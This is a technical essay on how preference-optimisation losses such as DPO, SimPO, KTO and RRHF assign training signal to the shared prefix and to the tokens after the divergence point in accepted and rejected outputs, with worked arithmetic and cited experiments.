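# Credit assignment in preference optimisation: penalising the whole rejected sequence or only the point where it diverges

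## Preference pairs, sequence probabilities and the question of blame

Preference optimisation is a stage of training in which a large language model learns from comparisons between outputs. Each training example contains a prompt, an accepted output that some judge preferred, and a rejected output. Training makes the accepted output more probable relative to the rejected one. By this stage, the model has already learnt to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good answers.

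The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

The judge compares whole outputs, but the model produces each output one token at a time, and training can only raise or lower the probabilities of those tokens. The designer of a loss therefore has to decide which tokens in the rejected output should become less probable. This decision matters most when that output is largely fine.

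### Tokens and the probability of an output

A language model writes text in tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, numbers and punctuation marks. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows a short summary token by token, with "Said" split into "S" and "aid", and "38k" into "38" and "k". At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability based on the prompt and all the tokens so far. It then adds one token to the end of the text and repeats the process.

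The probability of a complete output is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an output of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $\pi$ the model. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is their product, 0.36. The product of hundreds of probabilities is usually very small, so software adds their logarithms. In this example, the natural logs are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which sum to −1.02, the natural log of 0.36.

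Each factor depends on all the text before its token. The token "5" has one probability after "102 +" and another after "112 +", so a token that occurs in both outputs of a pair contributes the same factor to both only if all the text before it is identical.

### How a preference pair comes about

In the original method, Rafailov and colleagues sample two outputs from the model for each prompt, and human labellers mark the one they prefer. This mark is the only feedback the loss uses, and it doesn't show where the rejected output went wrong.

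Models have since taken over much of the judging. According to Lambert, most popular datasets are now made by having a strong model rate the outputs of other models, an approach that began with the UltraFeedback dataset. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, had each model write five answers per prompt, ranked them with a reward model (a network that scores outputs), and kept the best and worst as the pair. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead used a model with 32 billion parameters to write the accepted outputs and one with 0.6 billion to write the rejected ones.

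How a preference pair is made affects how much text the two outputs share. Answers from two very different models will probably diverge within a few words. Two samples from one model on a short arithmetic problem may match for much longer, and if someone makes the rejected output by changing a single fact in the accepted one, the two are nearly identical. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a token-weighted variant of DPO, notes that DPO training can lower the probability of the accepted output, particularly when the two outputs differ in only a few tokens.

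### The DPO loss

Before DPO, researchers usually trained a reward model on the pairs, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward while penalising drift from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to optimise the same objective with a single loss. Their derivation begins with the model that best balances reward against drift. For any reward function $r$, that model's probability for an output is the starting model's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. Solving this formula for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

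The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons in which the chance that a judge prefers one output depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so the prompt-only term drops out of that difference. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,\ell(y^+)-\beta\,\ell(y^-)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

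The accepted output is $y^+$ and the rejected output is $y^-$. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio $\ell(y)$ is an output's log-probability under $\pi_\theta$ minus its log-probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A larger coefficient $\beta$ in the loss keeps the trained model closer to the reference, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 6*. The sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

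Because an output's log-probability is a sum over tokens, the loss splits up in the same way. Write $\ell_t$ for the log-ratio of the token at position $t$, which compares the two models' probabilities for that one token after the same earlier text. An output's $\ell(y)$ is the sum of its $\ell_t$.

Then, for one pair whose outputs have $T^+$ and $T^-$ tokens,

$$m=\beta\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T^+}\ell_t^{+}-\sum_{t=1}^{T^-}\ell_t^{-}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)$$

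The margin $m$ is the accepted output's score minus the rejected output's score, and the loss falls as $m$ rises. Zhao and colleagues describe this calculation as a uniform summation, in which every token's log-ratio has the same weight, whether the token is a comma or the mistake that caused the output to be rejected.

The uniformity carries over to the training step. Gradient descent changes the parameters in the direction

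$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{+}\mid x,y^{+}_{<t})-\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t^{-}\mid x,y^{-}_{<t})\right]$$

which raises the log-probability of the accepted tokens and lowers that of the rejected ones. The factor in front is a single number for the whole pair. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so every log-ratio is zero, the margin is zero and $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the default in the original experiments, each token's gradient then has a coefficient of 0.05, positive or negative. Once the margin reaches 2 the coefficient has shrunk to about 0.012. Equal coefficients do not mean equal effects, though, since a token that the model already considers almost certain has a small gradient to begin with.

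This shrinking factor matters for any method that lowers probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline without it, which raised the log-probability of accepted outputs and lowered that of rejected ones. On a summarisation task, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when". They attributed this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities.

### A worked pair

Take the prompt "What is 17 × 6 + 5?". The accepted output is "17 × 6 = 102, and 102 + 5 = 107", and the rejected output is "17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 5 = 117". If each number counts as one token, both outputs have twelve tokens:

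| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 17 | × | 6 | = | **102** | , | and | 102 | + | 5 | = | 107 |
| Rejected | 17 | × | 6 | = | **112** | , | and | 112 | + | 5 | = | 117 |

Positions 1 to 4 are the shared prefix, the tokens with which both outputs begin. Position 5 is the divergence point, the first position at which the tokens differ. The seven tokens after it form each output's suffix. (A tokeniser that splits numbers into digits would put the divergence one digit later, because 102 and 112 both begin with 1.)

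The rejected output contains one mistake, the product 112. The model then copies that result into the next step and adds correctly, writing "112 + 5 = 117". The final answer is still wrong, so a judge who compares final answers will rightly reject the output. But when DPO lowers the probability of "117" after "112 + 5 =", it lowers the probability of a correct sum.

The two suffixes have the same token at five of their seven positions (the comma, "and", "+", "5" and the second "="), but each of these tokens follows different text in the two outputs, so its log-ratio is a different quantity in each.

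### One label, many tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the many decisions behind a single outcome were responsible for it. *CAPO* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for reasoning models, adds "and to what extent". The problem is much older than language models. A chess program that loses a game receives only the result as feedback, after dozens of moves of varying quality. In the worked pair, the outcome is one label and the decisions are twelve tokens, but real outputs are far longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in reinforcement learning, puts a single reasoning output at about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. He also describes a software agent that makes one wrong tool call on its third turn. A method that scores the whole episode penalises dozens of correct later actions as heavily as that mistake. The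 "117" in the worked pair corresponds to those later actions.

A preference pair gives more information than a single failed output, because the accepted output shows where a better answer diverged. That point is only a hint about where the error lies, since the two outputs can first differ in a harmless choice of words and the rejected one can go wrong much later. Some methods therefore look for the token that lowers the prefix value, which is the chance that the model will produce a good output if it continues from a given prefix.

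DPO may already assign blame to the right tokens. Its original derivation treats a whole response as one action, but Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derive the same loss with each token as an action. They prove that DPO's log-ratios can represent any token-by-token reward, provided that both outputs start from the same prompt and run to their natural end. To see what a trained model had learnt, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the position from entry level to management, and coloured each token by $\beta$ times its log-ratio. The altered tokens stood out, while the others kept comparable values.

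Uniform blame probably produces such a selective result through averaging. Over thousands of pairs, a token such as "+" appears about equally often in accepted and rejected outputs, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability largely cancel, whereas "17 × 6 = 112" should appear almost only in rejected ones. This would take a lot of varied data, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues say that the training data determines how close the learned token rewards come to the true ones.

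Other work has found that DPO assigns blame less precisely. In a worked pair in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave nearly uniform rewards across tokens, although it did mark down several wrong ones. The paper compares DPO with a rival method it proposes, which was a reason to look for this weakness. Zhao and colleagues cite a finding that the same signal can give undue importance to punctuation and line breaks, and suggest that such noise reflects an early stage of training. In their runs, the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early on overlapped only partly with those at the end. The coloured summary and the near-uniform pair are both illustrations, not measurements over a dataset. They show that DPO can locate a planted error but sometimes does so only weakly, so a loss that specifies in advance which tokens to penalise could still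 help.

### Two separate cuts

A loss that does so leaves some tokens out. In the formula for the margin, this means giving each log-ratio a weight $w_t$ of 1 or 0:

$$m_w=\beta\left(\sum_{t} w_t^{+}\ell_t^{+}-\sum_{t} w_t^{-}\ell_t^{-}\right)$$

People often describe the aim as penalising "only the part that differs", which combines two separate decisions. Prefix masking zeroes the weights before the divergence point, and suffix truncation zeroes those after the divergent token or after the step that contains it. Masking only the prefix of the worked pair removes "17 × 6 =" from the loss but leaves "117" in it.

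The two decisions yield three candidate policies:

| Policy | Prefix masking | Suffix truncation | Rejected tokens that take the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole output | no | no | all 12: "17 × 6 = 112, and 112 + 5 = 117" |
| Everything from the divergence on | yes | no | 8: "112, and 112 + 5 = 117" |
| Divergent token or step only | yes | yes | 1: "112" |

The tokens that the last policy penalises depend on how a step is defined. If the step is the first clause, the loss also includes the comma after "112". In a long mathematical solution, a step may be a whole line, so the penalty again covers many tokens, including some that did not contribute to the error.

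Truncation can also treat the two outputs differently. A designer could cut the rejected output after "112" but keep all of the accepted one, to reinforce "102 + 5 = 107". The two sums in the margin would then cover different numbers of tokens, twelve for the accepted output and five for the rejected one if the prefix is included.

The table omits a fourth combination, truncation without masking, because under DPO it gives the same margin as the third policy. The log-ratios of the shared prefix are identical in both outputs, so they cancel. Masking the prefix therefore leaves the loss unchanged, but truncation changes it because the log-ratios of the suffixes don't cancel.

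## What happens to the shared prefix

The shared prefix cancels under DPO, so the loss pushes its probability neither up nor down. In several other preference losses it doesn't cancel, usually as a side effect of solving some other problem. These losses make the prefix more or less probable even though the judge expressed no opinion about it.

### Why the prefix cancels

Suppose the two outputs share their first $k$ tokens, so that the divergence point is position $k+1$. For every $t\le k$, both outputs have the same token after the same text, so the model gives it the same probability in each:

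$$\log\pi_\theta(y_t^+\mid x,y_{<t}^+)=\log\pi_\theta(y_t^-\mid x,y_{<t}^-)$$

The same holds for the reference model. When a loss subtracts one output's summed log-probability from the other's, the first $k$ terms disappear:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)=\sum_{t=k+1}^{T^+}\log\pi_\theta(y_t^+\mid x,y_{<t}^+)-\sum_{t=k+1}^{T^-}\log\pi_\theta(y_t^-\mid x,y_{<t}^-)$$

This equation is true for every setting of the parameters, so the prefix terms vanish from the gradient as well as from the value of the loss. It makes no difference what function the loss then applies to the result. (If one output is simply the other cut short, the divergence point is where the shorter one ends.)

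In the worked pair, suppose training has raised the log-probability of the shared prefix "17 × 6 =" by 0.2 in total. Both outputs' scores rise by 0.2, so the margin between them does not change. In practice, the cancellation holds only up to rounding error. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, also disturbs it if the two outputs get different random draws.

Moving the shared prefix into the prompt would not change the loss. The pair then becomes a choice between "102, and 102 + 5 = 107" and "112, and 112 + 5 = 117" as continuations of "What is 17 × 6 + 5? 17 × 6 =". The judge never compared this opening with another, such as "6 × 17 =", so the pair contains no evidence about whether the model should have begun with "17 × 6 =".

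### Which losses have this property

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, set out the formulas of the main preference losses of 2023 and 2024 side by side. Write $h$ for the accepted output's summed log-ratio minus the rejected output's. DPO's loss for one pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, and that of IPO (Identity Preference Optimization, 2023) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

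IPO moves $h$ towards a fixed target, whereas DPO keeps raising it. If $h$ overshoots the target, IPO reverses its push on the tokens that differ, but its push on the shared prefix is zero either way.

SLiC-HF, a form of Sequence Likelihood Calibration, also dates from 2023. Lambert calls it technically the first modern method of this family, although it did not catch on. Its ranking term has no reference model:

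$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\bigr)$$

The term falls to zero once the accepted output leads by $\delta$. Until then, it contains the same difference of sums, so the prefix cancels. The prefix also cancels in conservative DPO, a variant for noisy labels. Conservative DPO mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the opposite label, and both losses depend only on $h$.

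Shared prefix tokens appear in both the accepted and rejected sums of log-probabilities, so they cancel when DPO subtracts one sum from the other. In the DPO code that Lambert reproduces, this subtraction is the first line. Descriptions of DPO often miss the cancellation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes every accepted token as pushed up and every rejected token as pushed down, which is right for each sum taken separately but not for the shared tokens in their difference.

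Prefix masking therefore changes nothing in these losses. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, nevertheless adopted it. They built their preference pairs from search trees, whose branches often share a long opening, and masked that opening to stop training from overemphasising redundant tokens. When they added the mask to their training recipe, scores moved in both directions:

| Benchmark | Without mask | With mask |
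|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 48.6 | 51.0 |
| AIME (harder competition problems) | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| Blocksworld (planning) | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Instruction-following, Chinese | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Instruction-following, English | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Instruction-following, other languages | 78.1 | 79.1 |

The preference part of their loss can't explain these changes, because it was conservative DPO, in which the shared prefix cancels out. But by that stage the recipe also included a supervised term on the accepted output, and the prefix does count there. If the mask covered that term too, it removed training signal that raised the prefix's probability. If it didn't, the differences are probably variation between training runs. The fall on AIME is about one question out of 60.

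Yin and colleagues also picked rejected outputs that shared as little as possible with the accepted ones, arguing that too much overlap can harm DPO. That may well be true, but the prefix terms in the loss are not the cause, because they cancel. Outputs with a long common opening are often similar afterwards too, and the terms for those later tokens remain in the loss.

### When the opening needed help

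The cancellation has a cost if the model is unsure of the shared tokens and they happen to be right. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, ran into this when they trained models to extract structured records from text. Their accepted and rejected outputs were nearly identical records in JSON, a data format made of field names, brackets and quotation marks, and often differed by a single label. They point out that DPO gives no direct support to an uncertain token before the first difference, so any weakness left over from supervised fine-tuning can persist there. (Its probability may still drift, since the same parameters produce every token.)

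One remedy adds a supervised term that applies only to accepted tokens whose probability is below a threshold, usually 0.87. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, so that the term covered far fewer tokens, reduced the average F1 score (a measure of extraction accuracy out of 100) by 18.3 points on one dataset and 4.3 on the other. Cutting the term's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the score by only about one point on each. These results suggest that training directly on uncertain accepted tokens helps, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the prefix, because the term also covers tokens after the divergence point.

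### Length normalisation leaves a residue

A sum of log-probabilities tends to be lower for a longer output, since every extra token adds a negative number. Meng and colleagues argue that, when the accepted output is the longer one, a loss built on raw sums makes the model inflate its probability to compensate. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), their method from 2024, divides each sum by the output's length:

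$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{n^+}\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{n^-}\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Here $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of tokens in the accepted and rejected outputs, and $\gamma$ is a lead that the accepted output has to reach. A prefix token now has weight $1/n^+$ in one average and $1/n^-$ in the other. Leaving aside the factor that multiplies the whole gradient, its coefficient is

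$$\frac{1}{n^+}-\frac{1}{n^-}$$

The coefficient on the shared prefix's log-probability is zero only if the two outputs have the same length. It is positive when the accepted output is shorter, so the loss raises the prefix's probability in that case and lowers it when the accepted output is longer.

Take a pair that shares a 90-token prefix, with one output of 100 tokens and one of 150:

| Tokens | Accepted 100, rejected 150 | Accepted 150, rejected 100 |
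|---|---|---|
| Each prefix token | +0.0033 | −0.0033 |
| All 90 prefix tokens | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Rest of the accepted output | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Rest of the rejected output | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The last three rows add up to zero in both columns because averaging gives each output a total weight of one. In the second column, the 90-token opening shared with the output that the judge preferred receives three times as much downward weight as the ten tokens that set the rejected output apart.

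This doesn't happen in the worked pair, because both outputs have twelve tokens. But if adding a check of the answer extended the accepted output to 24 tokens, each token in "17 × 6 =" would have a coefficient of 1/24 − 1/12, or about −0.04. The negative coefficient would teach the model to avoid a correct opening because the better answer included a check.

These weights overstate the effect on many real pairs, because the gradient on a token's raw score is proportional to $1-p$ for a token of probability $p$. When two samples from one model share their first 90 tokens, it is usually because the model gave most of those tokens a probability close to 1, so the gradient on their scores is small. The effect matters more when an editor has made the rejected output by altering the accepted one, because the shared opening can then contain tokens to which the model gives a low probability.

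SimPO's effect on shared openings across a whole dataset depends on which outputs tend to be longer. If accepted outputs are longer about as often as they are shorter, the increases and decreases in the probability of shared openings largely offset each other. Lambert notes that model judges such as GPT-4 have a known length bias. Where a judge favours long answers, SimPO lowers the probability of shared openings on average. To teach a model brevity, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, sampled 16 outputs per question, then accepted the shortest and rejected the longest. With SimPO, the probability of any opening shared by such a pair goes up.

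There are still good reasons to normalise. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO produced longer and worse outputs without length normalisation, which remains in use. *Limite 1B* (2026) applies it to DPO by averaging the log-ratios, with $\beta$ at 5. The reference model doesn't remove the residual push on the shared prefix. Even at the start of training, when the margin is zero, a prefix token's coefficient in the gradient is $1/n^+-1/n^-$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that length-normalised DPO reduces length gaming but can hurt instruction-following. The push on shared prefixes could be part of the reason for that harm, although I know of no evidence that separates it from the other effects of normalising.

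Random sampling, another correction for length bias, also leaves a net push on the shared prefix. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) randomly samples tokens from the longer output, keeping only as many as the shorter one has. In the example, all 90 prefix tokens of the 100-token output stay in the loss, but each prefix token of the 150-token output is kept with a probability of two thirds. On average, a third of the push on each prefix token remains. As under length normalisation, this push is upward when the accepted output is shorter and downward when it is longer.

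### Losses that score each output separately

In DPO, the chosen and rejected outputs push the probability of the shared prefix in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel because the same factor, $\sigma(-m)$, scales both. A loss that scores each output separately may scale them differently, so they may not fully cancel.

Unlikelihood training, which dates from 2019, is the simplest case. For each token that the model should avoid, it minimises $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Applied to a whole rejected output, it lowers every token of the prefix. Suppose the accepted output has an ordinary supervised loss, $-\log p$, with the same weight. A prefix token then has the combined loss

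$$-\log p-\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=0.5$. Training pulls each shared token towards a probability of one half, raising those below it and lowering those above. In the worked pair, the "=" after "17 × 6" should be almost certain. At a probability of 0.98, the downward push on its log-probability is 49 times as strong as the upward one.

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, 2024) learns from single outputs marked good or bad, so it does not need pairs. If a dataset does contain both members of a pair, their joint contribution to the loss is

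$$-\lambda_+\,\sigma\bigl(s^+-z\bigr)-\lambda_-\,\sigma\bigl(z-s^-\bigr)$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are $\beta$ times each output's summed log-ratio, $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are weights, and $z$ is a baseline that tracks how far the model has moved from its reference. (Meng and colleagues print a plus sign before the second term. This looks like a misprint, since the loss would then raise rejected outputs.) With the baseline held fixed, the coefficient of a prefix token is

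$$\beta\bigl[\lambda_+\,g(s^+-z)-\lambda_-\,g(s^--z)\bigr],\qquad g(u)=\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$$

The function $g$ peaks at 0.25 when $u$ is zero and shrinks on both sides. At the start of training both scores equal the baseline, so with equal weights the two outputs' effects on the prefix cancel. Afterwards, the output whose score is nearer the baseline has the larger effect. If the accepted output is 0.5 above the baseline and the rejected one 2 below it, the two values of $g$ are 0.235 and 0.105, and the prefix becomes more likely. If the distances are swapped, it becomes less likely. When a rejected output has no accepted partner in the data, nothing offsets its effect, and its whole opening becomes less likely.

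### Supervised terms raise the prefix

Many methods add a supervised term that rewards the model for imitating the accepted output. The full SLiC-HF loss, as Meng and colleagues give it, adds $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ to the ranking term. The ranking term does not affect the shared prefix, so the supervised term, with weight $\lambda$, produces a net increase in the probability of each prefix token.

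RRHF combines a supervised term with length normalisation. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, score each output by its average log-probability $p_i$ and add two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\ p_i-p_j)\;-\;\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^{*}_t\mid x,y^{*}_{<t})$$

The ranking loss penalises every case in which an output with a lower reward $r_i$ has a higher average log-probability per token than one with a higher reward $r_j$. It requires no margin, so its leftover gradient on the shared prefix disappears as soon as the order is right. The imitation loss trains the model to imitate $y^*$, the output with the highest reward, and doesn't divide by length.

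That makes the supervised term much larger than the ranking term. For the pair with the 90-token prefix, the supervised term adds 90 to the prefix coefficients, while the ranking term contributes at most 0.30 in either direction. RRHF therefore raises the prefix's probability whichever output is longer. Yuan and colleagues also tried multiplying the ranking term by 10 and by 100, which made results worse. Even multiplied by 100, the ranking term would contribute at most 30, compared with 90 from the supervised term.

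Whether this increase in probability helps depends on the quality of the shared opening. Fodeh and colleagues had reference records to imitate, so raising the probability of an uncertain token made sense. In ordinary preference data, the accepted output is only the better of two, and both may begin with the same needless preamble, which a supervised term teaches the model to repeat.

A loss can also change the probability of the shared prefix by weighting only one output. *GAW-PO* reduces the weights of selected tokens in the rejected output and leaves the accepted output unchanged. A shared token with weight $w_t$ in the rejected output then has a net coefficient of $1-w_t$, so the loss raises its probability. Masking the prefix in the rejected output alone is the extreme case, where $w_t=0$ and the loss raises the probability of the whole prefix at full strength.

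*TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on making models less sycophantic in dialogue about autism therapy, reports an experiment that gave shared tokens zero weight in both outputs. The NSR score fell from 92.31 to 87.91, and outputs became longer and more repetitive. The paper concludes that shared tokens are necessary anchors. But a shared prefix with equal weights in both outputs has no effect under DPO, whether the weight is zero or one. The drop could come from zeroing shared tokens after the divergence point, or from removing a one-sided training signal that the main method applied to the opening, so it is not evidence against masking the prefix in plain DPO.

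### Masks that only save computation

"Prefix sharing" is an efficiency technique that doesn't affect credit assignment. Standard DPO code processes the prompt twice, once in a sequence with the accepted output and once in a sequence with the rejected one. Wang and Hegde (2024), in *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing*, put the prompt and both outputs into one sequence. An attention mask, which limits the earlier tokens the model can use at each position, hides the accepted output while the model processes the rejected one. Each token also keeps the position number it would have had in a separate sequence, so its log-probability doesn't change.

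A loss mask removes selected tokens' log-probabilities from the loss, but the model still uses those tokens to predict later ones.

Wang and Hegde found that training ran at 1.1 to 1.5 times the usual speed, with no effect on convergence. The gain was largest for long sequences with long prompts. On a summarisation dataset whose prompts were typically 11 times as long as the outputs, training ran at only 1.12 times the usual speed because the sequences were short. Packing several examples into one sequence raised this to 1.35 times.

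They shared only the prompt, but the cancellation proof implies that DPO code could also share the common opening of the outputs. For the outputs of 100 and 150 tokens, the model would process 160 output tokens instead of 250, and the loss would be identical.

Under SimPO, the same shortcut can change the loss. If the code moves the 90 shared tokens into the prompt and measures length from there, the outputs have 10 and 60 tokens. The prefix residue disappears, but each remaining accepted token now has weight 1/10 instead of 1/100, and each remaining rejected token has 1/60 instead of 1/150. If the code masks the prefix but still divides by 100 and 150, the remaining tokens keep their old weights, which add up to 0.10 for the accepted output and 0.40 for the rejected one. Masking a prefix in a length-normalised loss therefore requires deciding whether the masked tokens count towards the length.

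## What happens to the tokens after the divergence

Once the shared prefix has cancelled, the DPO update gives every remaining token a coefficient of the same size, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, positive in the accepted output and negative in the rejected one. In the worked pair, the update therefore penalises the seven tokens after "112" with the same weight as "112" itself, although they contain no new mistake.

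Lowering the probability of "117" after "112 + 5 =" could weaken correct addition elsewhere, because the same parameters produce sums in every other context. The accepted output offsets some of this by raising the probability of "107" after "102 + 5 =". How much it offsets depends on the network, because the terms after the divergence point do not cancel in the loss itself.

### How much of the push reaches the mistake

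The push on each token's raw score, the number the model converts into a probability $p$, still scales with $1-p$. Suppose the divergent token of a rejected output has probability 0.3 and 50 suffix tokens have probability 0.8 each. The divergent token contributes 0.7 and the suffix contributes 50 × 0.2 = 10, so the mistake accounts for about 6.5% of the total push of 10.7.

That share depends on how long and how predictable the suffix is:

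| Suffix tokens | Probability of each | Share of the divergent token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.8 | 33% |
| 50 | 0.8 | 6.5% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 41% |
| 500 | 0.98 | 6.5% |

Arithmetic that follows from an earlier mistake is often very predictable, so each of its tokens contributes little to the training update. In a long solution, these tokens together can still outweigh the mistake. Each token's share of the update is only a rough guide to its effect, because the shares are calculated by adding up the sizes of gradients that may reinforce or oppose each other inside the network.

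### A low loss with the mistake intact

Now suppose training lowers the natural log-probability of each of the 50 suffix tokens by 1, so each probability falls from 0.8 to about 0.29. With $\beta$ at 0.1, this adds 50 × 0.1 = 5 to the margin. The loss for the pair drops from 0.69 to 0.007. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ drops from 0.5 to 0.0067, so every token's coefficient is about one seventy-fifth of its starting value.

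Training on this pair has nearly stopped, yet the divergent token can still have probability 0.3. The model would then make the mistake as often as before, and would only be less likely to continue as the rejected output did.

Gradient descent would not normally go to this extreme. In a model with separate, freely adjustable scores at every position, where the accepted token at the divergence point has probability 0.5, one small step lowers the log-probability of the rejected divergent token by 1.2 units and that of each suffix token by at most 0.08. Real networks share parameters across positions, so the updates from 50 similar suffix tokens can add up. The extreme case shows that a low loss is poor evidence that the model has stopped choosing the wrong token, but it doesn't predict what DPO will do.

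Suffix truncation prevents this. If the loss contains only "102" and "112", lowering "112" by one nat adds 0.1 to the margin and the coefficient barely changes. The same $\beta$ then has a much stronger effect on that one token, because the two log-ratios must differ by 50 nats to reach a margin of 5. Truncation would probably require a larger $\beta$ or an earlier stop.

The underlying difficulty is that many combinations of token probabilities produce the same margin. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind RRHF, describe the same problem for whole outputs in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. A margin-based loss specifies the gap between the accepted and rejected outputs, but not whether either becomes more or less probable.

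### When the accepted output loses probability

The gap can widen while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected output falls further. To see when this happens, write $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the two outputs' log-probabilities. A DPO step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $C(g^+-g^-)$, where $C=\eta\beta\sigma(-m)$. For a small step, the change in any log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters:

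$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)\approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g^+,g^-\rangle-\|g^-\|^2\right)$$

The accepted output therefore loses probability when

$$\langle g^+,g^-\rangle>\|g^+\|^2$$

Subtracting the second change from the first gives $C\|g^+-g^-\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin never falls. The change in each output's probability depends on the other output's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement.

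If the gradients have length 10 for the accepted output and 12 for the rejected one, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, their inner product is 96. In units of $C$, the accepted output then gains 4 and the rejected output loses 48. If the cosine is 0.9, the inner product is 108, and the accepted output loses 8 while the rejected one loses 36.

The condition can hold only if the rejected gradient is longer than the accepted one, since an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer. When the accepted gradient is longer, the opposite failure can occur, in which both outputs gain probability.

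One experiment compared ten preference losses by training Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on a summarisation dataset. DPO lowered the log-probability of both the accepted and the rejected output. Losses with an explicit term for the accepted output, including SLiC-HF and RRHF, raised that output's log-probability. This fits the analysis, because such a term strengthens the upward push on the accepted output without strengthening the downward push on the rejected one.

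### Why near-identical pairs are at risk

Two outputs that share most of their tokens have similar gradients, but the shared prefix is not what satisfies the condition. Let $a$ be the gradient of the prefix's log-probability, and let $b^+$ and $b^-$ be the gradients of everything from the divergence point on. Then $g^+=a+b^+$ and $g^-=a+b^-$, and the condition becomes

$$\langle a+b^+,\;b^--b^+\rangle>0$$

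The squared length of $a$ appears on both sides and cancels. A long shared opening makes the two gradients more alike, but does not by itself make the accepted output less probable. That risk comes mainly from the tokens after the divergence.

Yuan and colleagues analyse a pair of equal length that differs in one token in the middle and has identical tokens on both sides of it. In their simplified model, the scores at the same position of the two outputs move together. One DPO step then has three effects on the accepted output:

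- Tokens before the difference keep their probability.
- The differing token becomes more probable.
- Each later token becomes less probable.

The third effect depends on an assumption, taken from earlier work by Pal and colleagues, that each later token is more probable in the accepted output than in the rejected one. A token's gradient is larger where the token is less probable, so the rejected output pushes its probability down more than the accepted output pushes it up.

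Suppose that, where the outputs diverge, the accepted token has probability 0.5 and the rejected token 0.3. The accepted token gains 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 units of log-probability. (The printed theorem reverses the sign of the difference between the two probabilities, but the result is positive either way.) Suppose also that each later token has probability 0.9 in the accepted output and 0.8 in the rejected one, with all the remaining probability on a single alternative. Each later token in the accepted output then loses 0.02 units. Forty such tokens cancel the gain, and any more make the accepted output less probable overall.

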